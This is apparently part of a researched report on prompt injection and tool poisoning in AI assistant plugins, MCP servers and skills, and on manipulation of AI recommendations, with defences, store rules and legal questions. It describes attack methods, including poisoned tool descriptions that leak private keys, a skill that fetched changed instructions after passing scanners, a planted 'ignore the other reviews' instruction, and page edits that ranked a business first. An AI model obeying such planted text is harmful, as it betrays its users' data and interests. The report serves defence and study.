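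Newer models can have the same weakness. In 2026 tests by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted every injection in a tool's output but followed many of those in tool descriptions.

### What did researchers find in ChatGPT's first plugin store?

*LLM Platform Security* (2023) studied 268 plugins from ChatGPT's store as of 6 June 2023, plus a few later ones. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner read the plugins' descriptions and technical specifications, then installed the suspicious ones and tried them in ChatGPT.

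They grouped possible attacks by the parties involved: plugins and users, plugins and the platform, or two plugins. The platform can be the attacker too, for example by diverting a plugin's requests to its own service. The table shows some of the attack classes.

| Parties | Possible attack | Plugins with the potential | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 | A travel plugin could show the most profitable flight instead of the cheapest (hypothetical) |
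| Plugin and user | Collect too much data | 35 | PDF Exporter received a conversation that contained login details |
| Plugin and user | Take over an account | 27 | Two plugins named Upskillr had the same code but different developers |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the conversation | 6 | AMZPRO changed the language of ChatGPT's answers |
| Plugin and plugin | Take another plugin's requests | 12 | A user asked to shop through Tira, and ChatGPT used Jio |

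These figures count plugins that could have carried out such attacks, not plugins that did. The researchers noted that bugs or poor design might explain what they found. PDF Exporter, for instance, needed the conversation to turn it into a PDF. Two server management plugins were riskier. One asked users for their passwords or private keys, and the other asked for permission to log in to their machines.

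AMZPRO is the closest of these examples to tool poisoning. It helped sellers write Amazon product descriptions, and its own description contained an instruction to always reply in English. When the plugin was switched on but not in use, ChatGPT replied in English to a request written in Urdu. The effect was minor, but it showed in July 2023, 20 months before Invariant's post, that a plugin's description could change ChatGPT's behavior even when ChatGPT didn't call the plugin.

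OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform, but the researchers disagreed. They also learned that at least one plugin's vendor had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it. They recommended that the platform host plugins' code so that it could review every update, limit the plugins' permissions, and run them separately, as IsolateGPT later did.

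### How common are injections in plugins?

Ox Security, which sells security products, analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components included MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python code. A skill is a text file of instructions that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or imported. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none ran code when installed or imported, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

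These are shares of the flagged components, not of all components. If Ox had flagged 100 of 10,000 MCP servers, the 22% would be 22 servers, or 0.22% of the total. Without knowing how many components Ox flagged, a user can't tell how likely a randomly chosen plugin is to be hostile. The shares do suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many attacks, especially in skills, where the attack is often just text.

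### Review and verified publishers

Review before listing is the main protection against a plugin that is malicious from the start, because a reviewer can read the description that users never see. Many marketplaces skip this step. When Ox Security submitted a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces in an earlier test, nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

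A reviewer can also miss an attack that is not yet in the plugin. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a test with a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the company changed the material at the address after the skill had passed review. A store could reject skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere, but this would also exclude honest ones.

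Plugin stores can prevent impersonation by verifying publishers. This check could have shown which of the two Upskillr plugins came from the company of that name. For example, a store can give the developer a code to put on the company's website, which proves that the developer controls the site.

Verification does not show that a plugin is safe. Anthropic, whose directory lists both verified and community connectors, warns that "Verification isn't a security audit." Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was genuine, but customers' agents still received prompt injections from the company's servers. An attacker can also take over a verified publisher's account, as happened when one used Cline's credentials to release an altered version of its software.

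### Pinned and signed versions

Pinning protects against changes to a plugin's description after approval. The assistant or store computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved description, and compares it with the hash of the current description before each use. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the assistant can block the plugin until someone has reviewed the new text. Invariant recommended pinning in 2025.

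*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small firm's system that compares hashes once a day and searches tool descriptions for suspicious instructions. It caught all 20 poisoned tools the firm had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. Because the test was small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. A changed description could also go unnoticed between daily checks.

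Pinning has a more basic weakness, because the system treats the first version it sees as good. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the malicious MCP servers in Ox's analysis were already malicious in the first version Ox observed, so pinning them would have kept a malicious version in place.

Pinning a tool's description doesn't prevent changes to the program behind it. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on computers controlled by the publisher, where outsiders can't verify the code. A calculator on such a server could keep its approved description but start returning prompt injections with its answers.

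If the server runs on the user's own computer, the user can pin the whole program to one version. Many people instead configure the assistant to fetch the latest version every time it starts. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that the security vendor Noma argues skills are less exposed to rug pulls, because they are usually static files that users update by hand. However, AIR's test shows that a static file can link to instructions that change.

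A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular version of a plugin, and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker who can replace the file but does not have the key, though not a dishonest author, who can sign a poisoned description.

Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone approves the new version. It still would have protected Cline users pinned to an older version during the eight hours when the altered one was available.

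### Permissions and approvals

Narrow permissions limit what a plugin can reach directly. For example, they can stop a weather plugin from opening the user's mailbox. They would not have stopped Invariant's calculator, because Cursor read the user's files with its own access and passed them to the calculator. Limits therefore have to cover the data that an assistant may give a plugin. If the calculator had accepted only two short numbers, Cursor would have had almost no room to pass it a key.

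Requiring separate approval for reading and sending helps when hostile text arrives through an honest plugin. A malicious email can't make an assistant forward messages through a mail connector that the user has allowed only to read. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of GitHub's system for automated workflows, which runs its MCP server in read-only mode and handles changes through a separate job with its own permissions. Many organizations have not separated these abilities. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had access to sensitive data and untrusted text, the other two parts of the lethal trifecta.

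However, reading and sending are hard to separate when a plugin is hostile, because every call to a remote plugin sends its inputs to whoever runs the server. The calculator would count as read-only because it changed nothing on the user's computer, but it still received the key. An assistant that has read private data should therefore treat any call to an outside plugin as sending data.

MCP has labels that could help enforce such rules. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the standard's maintainers, explains that a server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, or in contact with outside systems. An assistant can then skip confirmation for read-only tools, or block tools with outside contact once it has read private data. But a hostile server can label its tools falsely, and the maintainers advise developers to rely on network controls or sandboxing for firm guarantees. They also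 note that most assistants trust all installed servers equally.

### Logs and removal

Investigators can use logs to learn what an attacker took and which other users to warn, though logs don't prevent an attack. To be useful against shadowing, a log has to contain the inputs of each call and the descriptions of all connected plugins. Otherwise, an investigator would see that the trusted email plugin had sent an email, but not that the calculator plugin had changed the recipient.

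Skills are harder to investigate. Noma points out that logs can record when an assistant loaded a skill and what it did afterward, but not which instruction caused the action. Detailed logs can also expose private data. For example, Anthropic records the full inputs and outputs of connector calls, which could include passages from a user's email.

Removing a plugin from a store protects people who have not yet installed it. If the plugin runs through the store owner's service, the owner may also be able to disconnect current users, but a copy on someone's own computer may keep working. Removal also can't recover stolen data, such as any private code that strangers had copied before OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin.

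### What do the standard and the stores require in late 2026?

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. The security considerations in MCP's *Tools* (2026) say that servers "MUST" check their inputs, control access, limit how often assistants can call them, and clean their outputs. They say that assistants "SHOULD" ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show them the inputs before each call, and keep logs, which makes these measures recommendations rather than requirements.

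The mandatory rules on that list therefore apply to the plugin, and a hostile plugin will ignore them. The measures that could protect users from such a plugin are optional. One important rule is mandatory for assistants, though. They must not trust a tool's labels unless the labels come from a trusted server.

The standard also allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends that the server notify assistants subscribed to such changes. An operator planning a rug pull would soon have an opportunity and could skip the notice. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no requirement to sign or pin descriptions among the changes in the July revision.

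The main stores are stricter:

| Control | MCP standard | ChatGPT directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | None | Before listing | Before and after listing |
| Publisher's identity | A server's name is not proof of identity | Identity checks | "Verified" and "community" labels |
| Changes to tools | Allowed | Daily scans; new tools wait for approval | Ongoing reviews |
| Sign-in to user accounts | Optional standard method | Checked during review | Standard method (OAuth 2.0) required |

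OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Its *Plugin guidelines* now cover MCP servers and skills-only plugins. Two developer firms, xmcp and Alpic, describe the identity checks and daily scans in detail. Holding back new tools protects well against one kind of rug pull, in which a plugin adds harmful tools after it is approved, but a scan can't reliably detect a server that behaves differently when a real user calls it.

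Anthropic (2026) reviews software when a developer submits it and again later. It also requires developers to label their tools as read-only or destructive, and missing labels account for 30% of rejections. Developers can still mislabel a tool, so the reviewer has to check the labels against what the tool does.

### Who should be responsible?

Responsibility is hard to assign because each party sees only part of the problem:

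| Party | What it can do | What it may be unable to see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model on poisoned descriptions | What a remote server does with data |
| Store | Read descriptions, hold back changes, remove plugins | Plugins installed from elsewhere |
| Plugin author | Request few permissions, protect publishing credentials | Other plugins in the same conversation |
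| Employer | Approve plugins, restrict their access, keep logs | Hidden instructions it has not checked for |
| User | Install few plugins, refuse suspicious requests | The full description and sometimes the data being sent |

OpenAI and Anthropic each develop models, run a plugin store, and design the approval windows in their own assistants, so they have far more control than any single user.

The case for holding users responsible rests on their consent, which is a weak basis when they lack the relevant information. The previous version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), included the principle that users must explicitly consent to data access and understand it, which respects their right to choose a risky plugin. But a Cursor user could not have understood a call when its window hid the private key, and most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command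 they could see.

It is reasonable to hold plugin authors responsible for their own products. Anthropic has connector authors agree to keep their connectors secure, respond promptly to problems and describe the connectors accurately. Unlike an established company, an anonymous attacker has no reputation to lose by breaking these promises. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

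A similar dispute concerns how much the standard itself should guarantee. MCP can start a server on the user's own computer by running a command. Ox argued in April 2026 that this design let attackers run their own commands and put up to 200,000 servers at risk, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Ox said Anthropic and the makers of two popular software kits replied that the behavior was "by design".

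Starting programs is a legitimate function, and a general standard can't specify which commands are safe on a particular computer. But if developers are responsible for the checks, every developer has to get them right. Ox says it coordinated more than 30 vulnerability reports across MCP products. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools.

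The July revision leaves more of the security work to developers and the organizations that run MCP systems, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has governed MCP since December 2025, presents the change as an advantage for employers. Each request now carries the information a server needs, so a company can more easily allow or block individual calls centrally. That helps a company with a security team, but not a person using an assistant at home.

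Rehberger argued on Embrace The Red in 2023 that the platform should enforce confirmation before a plugin acts, instead of leaving this to plugin developers and users. A platform can apply one rule to every plugin, including those by careless or hostile developers.

The main objection to strict control is that it costs money, delays updates and gives the platform power over its competitors. Iqbal and colleagues listed the platform as a possible attacker partly because it can use that power to favor its own services. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of unfair treatment but not eliminate it.

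The company behind the assistant should be mostly responsible for poisoned descriptions and changes after approval when the plugin is in its own store. It can inspect descriptions, hold back new versions and show users what data is about to be sent, none of which users can do alone. The plugin's author should remain responsible for what the plugin does with data it legitimately receives, because the store can't see what happens on the author's servers.

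This division doesn't work for plugins from outside the store. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* states that in business workspaces only owners and administrators can add custom MCP plugins, and each user must then link their own account. An employer that adds such a plugin takes over the store's role, so it should inspect the plugin's description and approve each change itself. A private user who installs one from an unreviewed marketplace may have nobody else to make these checks.

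## What protects recommendations from manipulation?

Controls on outgoing data can stop an assistant from sending a user's emails to a stranger, but they don't stop it from making biased recommendations. Those recommendations go to the user who asked for them, so there is no destination to block. The assistant also can't avoid reading sellers' text, because it has to read about products before it can recommend any.

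CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the planning model, has the same limit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which CaMeL contributor Edoardo Debenedetti also worked on, presents CaMeL as an example of its code-then-execute pattern and acknowledges that an injection can still alter the text of an email under this pattern. An assistant could therefore follow its shopping plan exactly and still repeat a planted claim in its answer.

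Asking the user to approve a purchase helps somewhat. A shopper may notice a three-pack when she wanted a single pack, but an approval window doesn't show her the better product the assistant left out.

### Three designs for a review summarizer

The product recommender in *Design Patterns* searches one online store for a category the user names, such as toasters, and summarizes each product's reviews. It can't buy anything. The paper considers attacks by hostile reviewers and by users, who might, for instance, try to make the assistant embarrass the company that runs it.

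The paper compares three designs:

- **Direct processing** puts all the reviews into one prompt. This takes no effort from the user, but a single hostile review can dictate the whole answer.
- **Data attribution** makes the model cite a passage from the reviews for every advantage and drawback. The user has to check the passages and perhaps count how many reviewers agree. The citations can support a recommendation, but they may not explain why another toaster is missing, so sabotage can go unnoticed. Reviewers can also learn what gets cited and write accordingly.
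- **Map-reduce** has a model read each review separately and fill in fixed fields, such as "good price" and "easy to use". A second step combines the fields and recommends the top few products. The user has to know which fields matter, although a model can suggest some.

Map-reduce gives the strongest protection, but it loses any information the fields don't cover. Without a field for safety, a review reporting that the toaster caught fire might not affect the summary.

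### Five reviews, one of them hostile

Suppose a toaster has five reviews, and its seller secretly wrote the fifth. That review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call this the best toaster on sale. A model reads each review separately and can answer only yes or no to three questions. In the worst case, the injection controls the model's answers for the fifth review, and all three are yes.

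| Review | Toasts evenly? | Easy to clean? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 (hostile) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **"Yes" in the four honest reviews** | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| **"Yes" in all five** | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Ordinary software counts the answers and puts the totals into a summary. The seller's instruction never reaches this step, because a yes-or-no field can't hold it. The summary still shows that most reviewers found the toaster hard to clean. The seller did turn an even split on durability into a majority, but an ordinary glowing review would have had the same effect.

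If m of n reviews are hostile, they can move the share of "yes" answers by at most m/n, which is 20 percentage points here. The seller would need three fake reviews to get a majority for "easy to clean", with four "yes" answers out of seven. This design therefore reduces prompt injection to the older problem of fake reviews, which a store can limit by accepting reviews only from buyers.

The protection disappears if one of the fields is free text, such as "other comments", and a model reads it when writing the summary. Map-reduce is also harder to apply to the open web. A store knows which product each review is about, but a buying guide may rank ten products, and an attacker who writes one can supply false answers for all of them.

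### Claims work better than commands

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* by Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tests how much a single web page can change a recommendation. The researchers saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found for four requests, such as the top five restaurants in a city. In each trial, another model had up to 20 attempts to edit one page so that a chosen business would come first, while the other pages stayed the same.

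The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. With the unedited pages, it never came first in 160 runs. When the researchers repeated the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business came first 93.6% of the time with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet.

Visible claims, including ready-made rankings, succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible commands succeeded in only 2 of 12. A filter that removed every command would miss the more effective method. But the study covers only eight combinations of request and model, and the assistant had already found the page in every case.

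In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a filter that detects persuasion techniques in listings. A model scores each listing on five techniques, including appeals to authority and attacks on competitors, and software moves any listing that uses one forcefully to the bottom of the ranking. The filter blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three, and it flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At that rate, a store with a million honest listings would wrongly flag about 12,000, so sellers would need a way to appeal.

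Rewriting every listing in neutral language blocked a similar share of attacks in a smaller test. But it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the filter.

A seller could get past the filter by listing every conceivable use for a product instead of arguing for it. Such text escaped detection in 119 of 120 cases and improved the product's rank in 17.5% of them. The filter also missed most listings with invented statistics. In their main tests, Yu and colleagues used the same older model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize. TopCited.ai, one of the organizations behind the study, already uses the filter in its product.

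### Do independent sources help?

An assistant could give independent tests more weight than a seller's claims about its own product. Comparing sources may help, since the fake cryptocurrency site in Zscaler's test fooled no model that could also see the real site.

A page on someone else's website can still be manipulated. In six of the eight combinations that Caville and colleagues tested, the edited page was a third-party blog or guide. A seller could pay for such a guide, create one under another name, or add a comment to an honest one. Agreement between several pages is weak evidence if the same seller influenced them all. Figures that sellers don't write, such as a software package's download count, are harder to fake than a favorable article.

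Another approach is to remove one source at a time and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages and recommends a hotel. The software then repeats the request ten times, leaving out a different page each time. If the hotel drops out of the answer only when page seven is missing, the assistant can warn the user that its recommendation depends on that page.

No study appears to have tested this as a defence. The 160 runs with unedited pages are mildly encouraging, because the chosen business kept the same position every time even when the wording of the answer varied. But in seven of the eight combinations that business was unranked, so the runs provide little evidence of how stable the top places are.

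The test would also flag an honest page if it were the only one with a thorough review, so flagged pages should be checked rather than automatically removed. A seller could evade the test by putting the same claim on two pages, because removing either one wouldn't change the recommendation. The software could also test pairs, but ten pages make 45 pairs, for a total of 56 runs per recommendation.

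### Memory entries and pre-filled links

Memory poisoning through pre-filled links, such as the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied, needs different controls. An assistant can limit the damage at several points, but no one has published measurements of how well any of these controls work against the buttons.

**Ignoring memory instructions in links** is the most direct measure. The assistant could still summarize the page but would refuse any instruction in the link to save something to memory. The software would need to track where text came from, but it wouldn't need to recognize suspicious words. A seller could respond by moving the instruction into the page or by persuading visitors to copy and paste a prompt.

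**Asking the user to approve each new memory** would at least make the attempt visible, but approval fatigue would weaken this control too. Few users would worry about a request to remember a cooking site as a good source of recipes, especially just after reading a recipe there. The request would be more informative if it showed that the entry came from a button on the site, not from anything the user typed.

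**Letting users view and delete memories** helps after a manipulative entry has been saved. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete individual entries or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises them to delete entries they don't remember creating and to clear the memory after clicking a questionable link. But Microsoft also says that users who suspected a problem wouldn't know how to check or fix it. A seller can make an entry hard to spot by wording it as a personal preference, such as a liking for detailed guides from a particular site. Clearing the whole memory removes that entry, but also deletes the preferences the user wanted to keep.

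Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This may expose an entry planted in the assistant's memory, but the same memory influences the explanation, so a plausible answer doesn't show that the recommendation is sound.

### What do search companies prohibit?

Google counts attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam. It separately bans hidden text meant to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background, but allows text intended for screen readers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added the wording about AI responses on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules applied to them.

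Microsoft banned prompt injection by name in Bing's webmaster guidelines in 2024. Under the rule, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, violators could be demoted or removed from search results. Microsoft revised the guidelines in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026). Search Engine Journal describes a new section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation" that also covers Copilot. Another section covers text designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

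These rules clearly prohibit the headphone shop's hidden command. They are less clear about a visible claim that the headphones are the best, which many honest shops also make. The penalties matter to an established shop that depends on search traffic, but a seller who can abandon one website and open another has little to lose. Removing a page from search also doesn't protect a user who opens it directly and asks a browser assistant about it.

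### Does consumer law cover planted instructions?

General advertising law could apply even though legislators didn't write it with AI assistants in mind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Troutman (2026) explains that the Lanham Act lets companies sue over false or misleading factual claims in advertising that are likely to deceive consumers and harm a competitor. These laws cover a planted lie about a product fairly well, but a bare command to recommend the product is harder to challenge because it makes no factual claim. A competitor would probably have to argue that the resulting recommendation misled consumers.

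The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may also be relevant because it prohibits hidden advertising, according to Net Influencer's *Inside the EU’s Coming Crackdown on Influencer Marketing*. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) focuses on businesses that use AI agents to serve customers. It states that such a business is responsible for its agent's behavior even if another company built the agent. A price-comparison service, for example, should give accurate results, explain how it ranks them, and disclose any links with suppliers. Companies that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

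The guidance requires a business to act quickly when its agent performs badly, so a comparison service that knew a seller was manipulating its results and did nothing might be breaking the law itself, though the guidance doesn't mention planted instructions.

In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. It targets the companies that build the systems, not sellers who manipulate them from outside. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the FTC had not finalized the proposal after public comments closed on 31 July, and that it has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake.

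As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have punished a seller for planting instructions. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000, but that case concerned false claims to customers about an AI-powered marketing service. The buttons in Microsoft's study might be a relatively easy first case, since real companies published them and the instructions are readable in the links.
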